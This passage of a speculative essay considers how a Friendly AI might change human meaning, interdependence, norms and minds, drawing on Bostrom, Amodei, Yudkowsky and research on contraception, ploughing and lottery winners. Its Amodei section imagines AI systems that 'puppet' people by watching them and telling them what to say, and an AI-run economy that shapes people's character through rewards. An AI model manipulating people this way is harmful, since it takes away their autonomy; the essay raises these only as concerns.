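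People who want difficulty and possible failure could turn to sport and games. They could climb Everest, even though the AI would carry them to the top if they asked. The reviewer pointed out that climbers can already hire a helicopter, and that everyone knows this doesn't count as climbing the mountain.

People who want to make a difference to somebody are harder to satisfy. Bostrom suggests that one person could promise to be sad unless another climbs the mountain, which gives the climber someone to save from sadness. The reviewer found this gimmicky and thought that playing for a team one's community cares about would be a more natural version. For people who reject any purpose invented for their benefit, Bostrom offers religious ritual and duties to the dead. A robot can't fast on someone's behalf, and if a grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, only they can do it.

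Hammerton explains why some philosophers would still object. On Thaddeus Metz's account of meaning, a meaningful life has to produce something good, and nobody's effort would do that in a world of deep redundancy. Bostrom replies that people could still love and appreciate what is good, and would have better opportunities to do so than they have now. He also develops his own theory, under which this can be enough for a meaningful life. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't defend the theory against its rivals, or say how much pleasure and beauty would make up for a given loss of meaning.

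These arguments concern what could make such a life worth living, which isn't always what people choose. Still, they bear on how familiar a post-instrumental world might look. People could still drink tea, play football, climb mountains and go to church, but much of this would depend on agreed rules. Cold and altitude make Everest hard to climb today, but if climbers could get help from an AI, it would be hard only if they agreed not to ask for it.

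Astral Codex Ten's reviewer doubted that sport would survive. Weightlifting is exciting because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could predict from someone's genes and training plan exactly how much they would lift in two years, there would be little point in watching. If athletes could choose their bodies, the contest would mostly be over which bodies the rules allowed. Religion might suffer too, if a superintelligence could establish which faith, if any, was true, or if people could edit out the wish to sin. Even after finishing Bostrom's book, the reviewer was not sure they could write a story about people in his utopia whose lives outsiders would recognise as happy and meaningful. This suggests that such lives are hard to picture, though medieval people would probably have had similar doubts about stories of modern office life.

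The reviewer liked an idea Bostrom mentions only briefly, zones in which utopia is suspended. A climber who fell into a crevasse there would really die. Suppose an injured climber shouts that they regret entering the zone and want to be rescued. An AI that acts for human good would have to decide whether to respect the earlier decision or the later one, and people would have to decide whether such zones should be legal without a safe word. The reviewer concluded that politics might remain a source of purpose, since questions like this would stay open however rich everyone was.

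### If people stopped needing one another

Most of the activities Bostrom describes involve other people, so their appeal depends largely on whether people would still want one another's company. *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence*, a talk written for a general audience, gives a reason to doubt that they would. The speaker thinks people either underestimate AI or wrongly imagine it as a hostile alien species, and predicts that the largest effects will come from superintelligent tools that serve human interests "too well". The talk is openly speculative, but this worry is unusually relevant to Friendly AI because it doesn't depend on anything going wrong with the machines.

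People treat one another decently partly because they may need something later. In a simple model from game theory, two neighbours can each do the other one favour a week. With each favour, the giver loses *c* and the receiver gains *b*. Each neighbour stops helping permanently if the other refuses, and the probability that they will still be neighbours the next week is always *w*. Someone who always helps gains *b* − *c* a week for an average of 1/(1 − *w*) weeks. Someone who accepts a favour and gives none gains *b* once and nothing afterwards. Helping is the better choice if (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) is greater than *b*, which simplifies to *w* > *c*/*b*.

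Suppose, with invented numbers, that a favour leaves the helper worse off by 1 and the neighbour better off by 5. Helping is then in both neighbours' interest if they have more than a 20% chance of staying neighbours from one week to the next. Now suppose that an AI would do the same job almost as well, so that a neighbour's help adds only 0.5 to what the AI would provide. The chance would have to be above 200%, which is impossible, so neither neighbour has a self-interested reason to help any more. A good reputation would lose value in the same way. People go to some trouble to seem honest because others might otherwise refuse to hire them, lend to them or marry them. They would go to less trouble if they could live well without any of these.

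But this argument leaves out that abundance makes favours easier to do as well as less necessary. In the model, if people had so much free time that a helper lost only 0.1 by doing a favour, the required chance would be 0.1/0.5, or 20% again. Neighbours might then help each other as readily as before, though much less would depend on it.

The model also assumes that people are kind only for what they can get. Altman believes that people are hard-wired to care about one another and not about machines, which is the obvious reply to the interdependence argument. Affection surely isn't just a form of trade, since parents love babies who can do nothing for them, and people grieve for friends who can no longer return a favour. But affection usually begins with contact, and need brings people into contact. Two people who would have become friends by sharing lifts to work may never meet if neither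 has a job or needs a lift.

The second half of Altman's claim, that people don't care much about machines, is less certain. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, observed in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that many people find it easier to discuss personal problems with an AI than with a therapist, because the AI is more patient. His own sister preferred Anthropic's model Claude to her doctors during a difficult pregnancy. The wish for attention and sympathy draws people together, but if machines can satisfy it, some people could turn to them instead of to each other.

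Amodei applies a similar argument to politics. In his view, democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population as a whole. A government that no longer needs people's work has less reason to listen to them, so the bargain behind democracy may stop working, and a norm that took centuries to establish could be lost.

The computer scientist David Duvenaud argued in an interview with Rob Wiblin that competition could still drive people into a race to the bottom even if everyone owned an AI that was perfectly aligned with them. He also thinks culture could drift in directions that are bad for people as machines begin to pass ideas to one another. Wiblin replied that people who owned all the AIs would still receive the income from them. That would protect their wealth, but rich people can still have very little influence over what their society comes to value.

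A single Friendly AI with power over the whole world could restrain this competition, but many AIs with separate loyalties could not. It could also make people's political rights independent of their usefulness. It would have more difficulty with friendship. It could introduce people to one another or make itself less appealing company, but it couldn't restore their old need for one another without withholding help it could give.

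### What Altman and Amodei expect to last

The leading arguments for limited change come from the heads of two AI companies. Altman relies largely on human adaptability. He writes that people can adapt to "almost anything", and expects living through the transition to feel "impressive but manageable". This fits poorly with his forecast that many people will live much as before, because people adapt to a new world by changing what they do and expect. Their adaptability explains why they might feel normal afterwards, but it is no reason to think they would be the same.

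In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei calls it "very likely a mistake" to think that a task becomes meaningless because an AI could do it better. He notes that most people are not the best in the world at anything, and this doesn't seem to trouble them. He spends days trying to get faster at cycling up a mountain, and doesn't mind that somebody elsewhere is much faster. He thinks that meaning comes mostly from relationships, and that people could still spend years on very hard projects, as researchers and aspiring film actors do now. He suggests that hunter-gatherers might have wrongly expected life without hunting and its rituals to be empty.

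In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he adds that people still devote their lives to chess, Go and mountaineering, and that others revere them for it, although machines do all of these better. This is good evidence that people can keep valuing an activity after machines surpass them at it, but weaker evidence that everyone could live this way. Chess players chose the game because they love it, and most of their admirers have jobs. The comparison with cycling has a similar gap, because a man who runs a large company can enjoy cycling slowly without wondering whether anyone needs him.

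Amodei considers the economic side harder than the question of meaning. Comparative advantage, which lets less productive workers still earn a living at whatever they are least bad at, should keep people employed for some time. In the long run, he expects AI to become so capable and cheap that the present economic system no longer makes sense. One replacement he imagines is an economy run by AI systems, which would give people resources for whatever the systems judged worth rewarding, based on human values. He offers this as a guess and admits that every such scheme has problems. But it could greatly change how people behave. If an AI paid people for being kind or curious, they would have a new reason to be so, or at least to appear so, and the AI could have a great deal of influence over their character without editing their brains.

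Amodei expects a large change in emotion, one of the five levels of change. He guesses that powerful AI could cure or prevent most mental illness within five to ten years, and could greatly expand people's cognitive and emotional abilities. The world might look much the same from outside, with familiar hobbies and friendships, but people would feel quite different from people today. He also expects political effects, because people with better mental health tend to support authoritarian leaders less.

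In his later essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he still holds that purpose doesn't depend on being the best at something, but he now says that society will have to break the link between producing economic value and feeling worthwhile, and might not manage it. Breaking that link would mean giving up the norm that adults should earn a living, so his case for familiar lives requires a considerable change in norms. He also worries about people who become addicted to AI, join a religion invented by one, or are "puppeted" by a system that watches everything they do and tells them what to say. Someone puppeted this way might live well by most measures, but without freedom or pride in doing things themselves.

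In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei ranks the need for meaning, purpose and agency above the need for income. He thinks government policy can't meet that need directly and can only give society time to work something out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he asks companies to slow AI development for safety reasons, although he still expects a world of "abundance and empowerment". The main change since 2024 is in his confidence that people will get through the transition well. The puppeted life in particular should trouble anyone who hopes for a Friendly AI, because advice that is always correct is very hard to refuse.

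### Using AI to stay the same

People could also use capable machines to resist change. Today, a strict religious community that wants to shield its children from outside ideas has to vet their books and films, find suitable teachers, and often accept that the children will have worse careers. An AI could write thousands of gripping novels that contain nothing the elders dislike, teach calculus superbly while leaving out evolution, and read every message a child receives. If nobody needed a career, worse job prospects would no longer be a drawback of a sheltered childhood. If nobody died of old age, the elders who wrote the rules could still be enforcing them a thousand years later. Much cultural change has happened because old people died and young people met outsiders, and a community like this could prevent both.

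Such a community might survive even if its members could ask a superintelligence whether their beliefs were true, because they may prefer familiar beliefs to true ones. A believer who learns that further reflection would end their faith may well decide not to reflect further, or may look for a different AI. Members may also have good reasons to stay away from the outside world, if other people's machines have filled it with irresistible entertainment and expert manipulation.

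All this assumes there are many AIs, each doing more or less what its owners want. A Friendly AI would have to consider the children's good as well as the parents' wishes, and it could make the outside world much less frightening. It might refuse to lie to a child about fossils, but it would have a weaker case for refusing an adult who understood the alternatives and asked for help keeping their faith.

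Even a community that succeeded in keeping its traditions would preserve less than it hoped. Its doctrines might be the same in the year 3000, but it would have ageless elders, machine tutors, and no poor or sick members to look after. Caring for such members is a large part of what belonging means in many congregations. Beliefs and norms can last while circumstances and daily conduct change completely, so it is hard to say whether such a group would have escaped the transformation. Meanwhile, its neighbours might be editing their own emotions, since abundance would make it cheaper both to keep old traditions and to alter minds.

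### Why a small edit may not stay small

Those neighbours might find the editing harder than it sounds. In two essays from the winter of 2008–09, *Growing Up Is Hard* and *Changing Emotions*, Yudkowsky argued that the mind doesn't have a separate dial for each trait, though people often talk about removing jealousy or adding ten points of intelligence as if it did. The parts of the brain evolved together, and each works properly only if the others are roughly like the ones it evolved alongside.

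One of Yudkowsky's examples is Williams syndrome, a genetic condition in which part of chromosome 7 is missing. People who have it are often extremely sociable and talk fluently, but struggle with arithmetic and simple problems about shapes. Yudkowsky drew on the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who noted that the back of the cortex is smaller than usual in this condition while the frontal lobes are largely spared. Deacon proposed that the frontal regions then have too much influence over the rest, so signals concerned with speech and social life dominate. On this account, changing the relative size of the brain's parts is enough to change someone's personality, even if no part grows.

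Enlarging a region to improve it could therefore have similar effects. Yudkowsky also argued more generally that if a simple change would make people much more intelligent with no downside, it would probably have evolved already, so an easy improvement is likely to have a hidden drawback. This rule has exceptions, because evolution favoured whatever left more descendants when food was short. A change that doubled the brain's energy use would have been a serious drawback then but would hardly matter now. Evolution also hasn't tested the brain over very long lives. Nobody has lived for a thousand years, so nobody knows whether an unaltered mind would stay sane that long, and people who refused all editing might eventually need some.

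*Changing Emotions* discusses a man who says he would like a female but otherwise identical copy of himself. Yudkowsky replied that no single switch in the brain would do this. A new body would need new circuits to control it. If the man's desires were to change as well, many regions of his brain would have to change together. His memories would then be a problem, because they are patterns laid down in particular circuits that would no longer exist in their old form. If the AI rewrote the memories too, it would in effect have replaced him with somebody else. To keep him the same person, it might have to build a brain that could run both sets of circuits, which would be more complicated than any human brain, male or female.

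Yudkowsky recognised that changing a man into a woman is in one way an unusually hard case, since adding one new emotion might disturb less of the existing mind. It is easy in another way, because billions of women already show that the resulting kind of mind works, an assurance that a new emotion would lack. The same distinction makes Amodei's hopes for psychiatry more plausible than his hopes for enhancement, because someone who recovers from depression returns to a condition that many people live in, which isn't true of someone with greatly expanded emotional abilities. Amodei suggested in 2026 that attempts to make people more intelligent might also make them more unstable or more eager for power.

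A superintelligence would remove part of this obstacle. Much of the danger comes from ignorance, and Yudkowsky thought a Friendly AI might be the best way to find a safe route. The search might still be slow. Amodei argues that even very capable AI will at first have to wait for data and slow experiments on living things, and that the complexity of biology will limit what it can do. He expects it to get around most of these limits in time, for example through better simulations. Simulating brains raises an ethical problem, because a simulation detailed enough to show how an edit would feel might itself be someone who feels it.

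Perfect knowledge of a mind would not remove the connections between its parts. Suppose, for example, that jealousy and romantic attachment share much of the same machinery. An AI that understood this machinery completely still couldn't remove one and leave the other exactly as it was. It could weaken both, or rebuild the machinery so that they no longer depended on each other, which would be a much bigger change than the person had asked for, although the AI would know its side effects in advance.

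If feelings come in bundles, people are less likely to change their nature gradually by shedding one inconvenient feeling after another, as Sotala fears. Each step would be larger and easier to notice, which would give people more reason to stop and think. People also can't always try a change and then reverse it. Yudkowsky considered emotions among the most dangerous things to alter because someone who makes the wrong change may no longer want to change back.

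Someone has to decide what counts as wrong here, and greater intelligence alone doesn't settle that. A Friendly AI might tell a woman who wanted to be rid of her jealousy that she could keep it, love her husband a little less, or accept a mind structured unlike any human mind before it. Many people in her position would probably choose to stay jealous.

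## What history shows about technology, norms and minds

People's circumstances and norms have changed many times without anyone editing their minds, and nobody has yet managed to remove jealousy that way. Those who expect a Friendly AI to bring radical change can cite how far norms have already moved, while others who expect limited change can cite how much of human life has stayed the same.

### What Franklin would make of the present

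In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), Yudkowsky imagined bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early 21st century. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but Yudkowsky also expected him to be "amazed, disgusted, and frightened." By the same reasoning, a future that went well would shock people today if they arrived without time to adapt, because some of the improvements themselves would offend their present ideas of decency. Yudkowsky thought people overlook this because, in hindsight, history looks like a move from absurd conditions to normal ones.

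In his 2004 paper on coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky asked how Americans of 1800 would have reacted to the America of 2000. Abolitionists might have been glad that slavery had ended, but most would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to them. From this comparison, he concluded that even a good future was "guaranteed" to horrify people today. His examples ranged from the end of private property to the breaking of several of today's strongest taboos. Future people might in turn be horrified by things that now seem harmless, such as sending children to school or keeping chimpanzees in cages.

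This makes it harder to check a Friendly AI's plans before it acts. A fair-minded person from 1800 might well have vetoed the year 2000 if given the power. But disgust at a change doesn't show that the change is good. Yudkowsky called "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying non-sequiturs. He pointed out that most possible changes make things worse, and that only a few discomforts come from things getting better.

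He also tried the idea on himself by inventing a fictional society based on ideas that offended him but were arguably good. Its people kept scientific knowledge secret and thought it rude to discuss it in public, much as people now avoid giving away the end of a film. He had meant to feel out of place there, but he soon began to wonder whether textbooks really did take the fun out of science. One writer's thought experiment is weak evidence, but it suggests that some of the shock comes from unfamiliarity and can fade quickly.

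"Guaranteed" is too strong. Franklin would have been delighted by antibiotics, and an AI that made only improvements of that sort might not horrify anyone. The argument works only if a better future also has different norms. We also can't learn much from it about the deeper levels of change, because Franklin would have felt his disgust with much the same brain that people have now. The Americans who no longer shared his disgust had grown up with other rules. To learn how and how quickly rules change, we need cases that someone has measured.

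### Contraception and shame

In 1900, about 6% of American women had had sex before marriage by age 19. A century later, about 75% had. *From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years* (Fernández-Villaverde, Greenwood and Guner, 2014) attributes much of this change to better contraception.

Their economic model describes an unmarried woman who weighs the enjoyment of a sexual relationship against her expected loss. The expected loss is the chance of pregnancy multiplied by the harm that a birth outside marriage would do her. Part of this harm is practical, because she would be less likely to find a good job and make a good marriage. The rest is the shame that her parents have taught her to feel, which is a little weaker if her friends behave as she does.

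The economists estimate that a sexually active young woman had a 72% chance of becoming pregnant within a year in 1900 and a 28% chance in 2002. These figures average over the contraceptive methods people used, including none. Because early relationships tend to be short, the model's estimate of the risk over the whole six years to age 19 is lower, at 45% in 1900 and 20% in 2002. In an invented example, the practical harm is 60 and the shame is 40.

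| | 1900 | 2002, same upbringing | 2002, milder upbringing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of pregnancy | 45% | 20% | 20% |
| Practical harm | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Shame | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Expected loss | 45 | 20 | 14 |

Behaviour can change before norms do. A woman who valued the relationship at 30 would have abstained in 1900 but not in 2002, even with the same desires and sense of shame.

The norm changes because instilling shame takes effort, and parents do it only to protect their daughters' prospects. Extra shame deters a daughter from sex in proportion to the risk of pregnancy, and the chance that deterring her prevents a pregnancy is that same risk. Other things being equal, the benefit of strictness is therefore proportional to the square of the risk. The risk had fallen from 0.45 to 0.20 by 2002, so its square had fallen from 0.20 to 0.04, and parents had about a fifth as much reason to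 be strict.

But the falling risk also gave parents a reason to stay strict, because more young women were close to changing their minds and a strict upbringing could sway more of them. In the simulation, the two effects roughly cancelled out until the 1980s, and then parents' efforts dropped sharply. A norm can apparently look stable for decades while the reason for it is disappearing.

The simulated share of women with premarital experience rises from 26% to 64%. The starting figure is much too high, but it falls to 17% if the model includes a church and state that also stigmatise unmarried births, partly because they have to support the children. If parents in the model stay as strict as in 1900, the final share is 53%, so most of the rise doesn't depend on a change in upbringing. The economists chose the model's settings to match American data from around 2000, so it shows how contraception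 could have produced most of the change but doesn't rule out other causes, such as the women's movement or the decline of religious belief.

Public opinion followed behaviour after a delay. In 1968, about 40% of 19-year-old women had had premarital sex, but only 15% of women thought it acceptable. By 1983, 73% of 19-year-old women had had premarital sex, and 45% of women thought it acceptable.

Living standards rose considerably between 1600 and 1900, but premarital sex became widespread only in the 20th century. So general wealth didn't end this norm, but a technology that reduced one particular danger apparently did. People dropped the prohibition quickly, yet many still keep religious rules about food. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues suggest that this is because sexual desire gave people an unusually strong reason to break it. If so, a norm that has lost its purpose may still survive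 until enough people want to do what it forbids. The norms most at risk under a Friendly AI would then be those that people already find burdensome, perhaps including the expectation that adults earn a living.

### The long influence of the plough

Some norms have outlasted the conditions that produced them by centuries. In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup proposed that differences in the position of women go back to differences in farming. A hoe suits either sex, and someone minding children can put it down at any moment. A plough takes more upper-body strength and is dangerous near small children, especially when an animal pulls it. In ploughing societies men therefore worked the fields and women worked at home, and people came to see this as the natural order.

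In *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) tested this idea. They combined anthropologists' records of traditional farming with maps of present-day languages to estimate what share of each country's people had ancestors who ploughed. They compared 165 countries, allowing for income, climate and earlier development. The share of women in the labour force was about 12 percentage points lower in a country where everyone's ancestors used the plough than in one where nobody's did. The average share across countries was 51%.

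Societies that already kept women at home may have been readier to adopt the plough. To check this, the economists looked at which crops would grow on each people's ancestral land. Wheat, barley and rye benefit more from ploughing than millet and sorghum do, although people use all five in similar ways. Peoples whose ancestral land suited wheat, barley and rye tend to have less equal gender roles today. This supports Boserup, provided that soil and climate did not affect the position of women in some other way.

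Children of immigrants offer another test, because they grow up with the same laws and economy as their neighbours. In Europe and the United States, those whose parents came from ploughing cultures held less equal views about gender, and the women among them were less likely to work. Families seem to have passed on a norm suited to plough farming even though their children grew up away from it.

Ancestral ploughing accounts for only about 6% of the variation in women's employment between countries. Within countries, the gap in women's employment is 4 percentage points in census data from eight nations and almost zero in a large international survey. People in the survey's ploughing districts were still about 10 percentage points more likely to say that men have more right to a job when jobs are scarce, so the belief seems to have outlasted the behaviour.

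Recent change has also been much larger than the inherited difference. The share of American women aged 35 to 44 in the labour force rose by 21 points, from 25% in 1950 to 46% in 1970, compared with 12 points for the estimated legacy of the plough. Yet the economists found a similar legacy in data from the 1950s and 1960s, which suggests that countries can change a great deal while the differences between them persist.

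Alesina and colleagues think such beliefs last partly because they work as rules of thumb, which save people from working out each decision afresh. A Friendly AI could make good advice very easy to get and so remove this reason for keeping an old rule. Other reasons would remain, such as laws that build on the rule and parents who teach it.

### Marriage rules and character

A norm about one part of life may also change what people are like in other parts. *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues, 2019) argues that medieval marriage rules made western Europeans more individualistic.

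Before the Church intervened, most Europeans lived in clans or similar networks of relatives, often held together by marriage between cousins. The Western Church, which became the Roman Catholic Church, banned such marriages and eventually extended the ban to sixth cousins. It also forbade polygamy, promoted marriage by choice and often required couples to set up their own household. By 1500 much of Europe lived in small, fairly independent families. Loyalty and obedience help people do well in a dense network of kin. Without one, people have to deal with strangers, so on this theory Europeans became more willing to trust outsiders and less inclined to conform.

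Schulz and colleagues calculated how many centuries each country's population had spent under the medieval Church, allowing for later migration. They compared this with a scale built from 17 psychological measures, including surveys and laboratory experiments. The correlation was 0.63, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Time under the Eastern Church, which never adopted the broad ban on cousin marriage, had a much weaker relationship with the same traits. They also found similar patterns among regions within European countries and among the adult children of immigrants.

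The researchers acknowledge that nobody can conclusively prove the causal chain without a decisive natural experiment. Countries that spent longer under the Western Church differ from others in many ways, including wealth. According to a Harvard University news release, *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019), nobody yet knows whether trust in strangers makes countries rich or wealth leads people to trust strangers. One of the researchers, Jonathan Beauchamp, rejected the idea that weaker family ties are better, since a close family provides a financial safety net. A Friendly AI could provide that safety net for everyone, which might loosen family ties much further.

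If the theory is right, a few Church rules about whom people could marry, motivated by concern about incest, gradually changed how much a whole population trusted strangers, without anyone altering a brain. Yudkowsky hoped an AI would set a few background rules and leave the details of people's lives alone. Over several centuries, even an AI this restrained might unintentionally have a large effect on people's character, unless it was much better than medieval bishops at predicting the effects of its rules.

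### What rising wealth has done to values

The American political scientist Ronald Inglehart proposed a more general account, which assumes that people care most about whatever is scarce, and that they form their basic values when young and mostly keep them. Someone who grew up hungry or in wartime should therefore still value order and economic security after becoming rich. Their grandchildren, who took both for granted, should care more about free expression and having a say in decisions.

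From 1970 onwards, survey researchers asked people in six western European countries to rank goals such as keeping order, fighting rising prices and protecting free speech. In the early 1970s, people who put order and prices first outnumbered those who put free speech and political participation first by about four to one. By 2000 the two groups were about equal. Much of the shift happened because younger people replaced older ones, as Inglehart had predicted.

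Societies have kept distinct values as they have grown richer. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (2000), Inglehart and Wayne Baker compared 65 societies and found that economic development generally went with more tolerant, secular and trusting attitudes. But historically Protestant, Orthodox and Confucian societies remained distinct after allowing for wealth, and the United States was much more religious than its income would suggest.

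This pattern suggests that under a Friendly AI, people would move further towards self-expression from many different starting points. But the surveys mostly record a change from insecurity to comfort. Someone who has never worried about food may not change much more when comfort becomes abundance. How people rank political goals is also weak evidence of how they feel from day to day.

### Two theories of foragers, farmers and what comes next

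The historian Ian Morris and the economist Robin Hanson have both tried to explain how human values have changed since the Stone Age, and their theories lead to different conclusions.

In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), Morris argues that values depend on how a society captures energy. Counting fuel as well as food, foragers use several thousand kilocalories per person per day, farming societies rarely more than about 30,000, and the richest industrial societies over 200,000. Foragers live in small mobile bands, where sharing works well and nobody can accumulate much, so they tend to disapprove of hierarchy. Farming requires settled labour and organisation, and farmers mostly came to accept kings, large differences in wealth and the authority of men over women. Industrial economies do better with mobile, educated workers of both sexes, and their citizens mostly favour democracy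 and sexual equality. In each period, he argues, societies whose values suited their source of energy outcompeted the rest.

In blog essays from 2010 and later in *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson says he thinks human instincts evolved to suit a forager's life, with plenty of leisure, travel, talk and sharing. Farming required behaviour that came much less naturally, such as long hours of dull work, lasting marriages and obedience to superiors. Farmers enforced it through religion, shame and the fear of ruin. Industrial wealth weakened these pressures, so people drifted back towards forager attitudes, except at work, where they still accept a lot of ranking and discipline.

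| | Morris | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| Why farmers' values differed from foragers' | They suited a different source of energy | Fear and social pressure overrode instinct |
| Why values changed again with industry | Industry rewarded different values | Wealth relieved the pressure |
| What abundance would bring | Values suited to the new economy, whatever those are | A further return to forager-like ways |

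Hanson's theory gives the clearer forecast. If a Friendly AI ended both poverty and compulsory work, people should become more playful and promiscuous, less religious and less willing to take orders. Many of today's norms would disappear, but the new ones would be partly familiar because human instincts would shape them. Hanson expects a different future, in which competition among copied minds drives wages back to subsistence and farmer-like values return. A Friendly AI might prevent that competition.

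Morris's theory explains values by what they contribute to a society's success. It would be harder to apply if machines did all the work and protected every society from its rivals, because badly suited values would no longer put a society at a disadvantage. Values might then change in almost any direction, or stay the same because there was no pressure to change.

The evidence fits neither theory well. On Hanson's account, growing wealth should have weakened sexual restraint before 1900, but there is little sign that it did. Foragers also varied more than either theory suggests. On the Pacific coast of North America, peoples who lived largely from rich salmon runs had hereditary nobles and kept slaves. They had more food than most foragers but much less equality, probably in part because a family could control a good fishing site and a store of dried fish. Abundance may therefore matter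 less than who controls it, which under a Friendly AI would depend on how the AI distributed resources.

### What has stayed the same

In *Human Universals* (1991), the anthropologist Donald Brown listed features that appear in every society anthropologists have described, including music, jokes, gossip, mourning and some form of marriage. These have survived the move from foraging to farming and then to industry, so there is no precedent so far for technology destroying them, as Sotala fears it will.

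But many of the entries are very broad. "Marriage" covers both a Catholic couple who may never divorce and a man with four wives, and moving from one arrangement to the other would feel like a big change. Every society has also had to cope with death, illness and people's need for one another. Mourning may be universal because human nature requires it or because everyone has had someone to mourn. A Friendly AI that ended ageing would make it possible to tell these explanations apart for the first time.

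The structure of personality also seems fairly stable. Psychologists often describe personality by five broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. Robert McCrae, Antonio Terracciano and colleagues (2005) had students in 50 cultures rate nearly 12,000 people they knew, and found much the same five traits in most places. But the raters were all students, who have a lot in common across countries. When Michael Gurven and colleagues (2013) studied the Tsimane, who forage and grow crops in the Bolivian lowlands, they did not find the five traits clearly. The answers grouped instead around how sociable and helpful people were and how hard they worked.

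This may mean that how traits cluster depends partly on the kinds of life a society offers. Where nearly everyone farms and hunts, a talkative person and a diligent one have fewer separate careers to grow into. A world of abundance might offer many more ways to live, so new clusters of traits could appear without any genetic change. Even if the clusters stayed the same, the average level of a trait could change. For example, people everywhere might vary along the same scale of trust, while some societies are much more trusting than others.

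The wish for status has lasted as well. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998) asked 257 students and staff at Harvard to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000, and in the other $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the first, accepting half the income to be ahead of others. The question was hypothetical and the respondents were not typical, but they were rich by historical standards and many still cared about rank.

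Norms can nevertheless lead people to seek status in opposite ways. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm described how many forager bands restrain would-be leaders by mocking or shunning anyone who boasts. People there seem to want status too, or the mockery would be unnecessary. A good hunter in such a band gains respect by being modest about a kill, while a successful person elsewhere might buy a showy car. Because the same motive can lead to such different behavior, evidence that people will still want status under a Friendly AI does little to show that they will behave in familiar ways.

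### How a Friendly AI could break the pattern

Genetic change can't explain the recent shifts. The American change in sexual behaviour took about four generations, which is far too short a time for evolution to have remade people's desires. Farming did lead to some genetic changes, such as many adults' ability to digest milk, but nobody has shown that genes explain why foragers and farmers hold different values. Human brains as they are can evidently support every way of life in the historical record, and perhaps others that nobody has tried.

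Norms have usually taken decades to adjust to new conditions. Approval of premarital sex lagged about fifteen years behind practice, and the shift in European political values took about thirty years. But opinion can change faster than one generation replaces another. In Gallup's polls, American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to about 70% in 2021, and many of the new supporters had previously opposed it.

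A Friendly AI could widen the gap between conditions and norms by changing conditions faster than ever before while slowing the change in norms. Contraception improved over a century, but an AI might introduce a comparable technology in a few months. If it also ended ageing, younger generations would almost stop replacing older ones, and people who formed their values in the 1970s could still be voting in the 2970s. People might then live for a very long time by norms suited to earlier conditions, unless they changed their minds more readily than most of Inglehart's respondents did.

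In every case described here, people's feelings were slow to change and hard to change back, and technology for editing minds would remove that limit. Parents in 1900 could influence how much shame a daughter felt only slowly, by raising her strictly, and neither they nor she could easily undo it later. With the right technology, a woman could reduce her own capacity for shame in an afternoon, and people might stop feeling a norm's force as soon as it lost its purpose. Parents could also use the technology to try to make a child's shame permanent. History has no example of either, so the lags measured in past societies are a poor guide to how long old feelings would last once people could edit them.

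## Experiments that changed people's income, work or brain chemistry

In historical cases such as the spread of contraception, several possible causes changed at once, so their effects are hard to separate. An experiment avoids this problem by changing one thing for some people and comparing them with similar people for whom it stayed the same. Researchers have done this with money, and less often with work and with drugs that act on mood or desire. Each of these changes is a small part of what a Friendly AI might bring about.

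### Lottery winners in Sweden

A lottery is a natural experiment, because chance decides who becomes richer. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) studied Swedish players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Most had won a scratch-card prize that took them onto a television show, where they drew another ticket that set the amount. People who drew under the same rules had the same odds of winning each prize, so later differences between winners of large and small prizes should come from the money. The national statistics agency sent the players a questionnaire that didn't mention lotteries, and 3,362 (69%) replied.

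*Pocketbook Politics* (Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues, 2024) used the same questionnaire to see whether wealth had changed people's values. The table shows the estimated effect of each $100,000 won, in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people vary, and about two thirds typically fall within one standard deviation of the average.

| What the questionnaire measured | Effect of $100,000 | 95% confidence interval |
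|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with own finances | +0.067 | 0.04 to 0.09 |
| Satisfaction with life overall | +0.037 | 0.01 to 0.06 |
| Happiness | +0.016 | −0.01 to 0.04 |
| Mental health | +0.013 | −0.02 to 0.04 |
| Opposition to taxes on capital | +0.044 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Belief that success comes from hard work | −0.028 | −0.06 to 0.01 |
| Leniency in moral judgements | +0.005 | −0.02 to 0.03 |

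These effects are small. The gain in life satisfaction is about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10, roughly what people gain from a daily commute that is 25 to 40 minutes shorter. But $100,000 comes to only about $6,000 a year over 20 years. Winners gained about as much life satisfaction as a comparison of Swedes whose incomes differ by that amount would predict. Their gains in happiness and mental health were only about a third of what the same comparison would predict, and could be zero. Much of the link between being rich and feeling good therefore probably has other causes, such as good health, which makes people feel better and also helps them earn.

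Winners turned against taxes on wealth, property and inheritance, which they now had more reason to oppose. Their moral views and their belief in hard work did not detectably change. This is fairly good evidence that moderate wealth doesn't fundamentally change an adult's values. But norms depend on what other people expect, and the winners' neighbours still went to work, so making one household richer can't show what would happen to a town's norms if everybody became rich. A project at Stockholm University will examine how a win affects relatives, neighbours and colleagues, but the winners will still be a small minority.

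### Getting used to good fortune

Adaptation is the return of feelings towards an earlier level after circumstances change. If it were complete, a Friendly AI could make everyone rich and leave them no happier than before. The best-known evidence for adaptation is *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They compared 22 winners of the Illinois State Lottery with 22 people from the same areas and found no statistically significant difference in happiness.

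Lindqvist and colleagues converted this result to their own units and got 0.014 standard deviations per $100,000, almost the same as their estimate of 0.016 for Sweden. But the older American study had so few winners that its data fit both no effect and an effect about four times as large, so it could not show that winners adapt completely.

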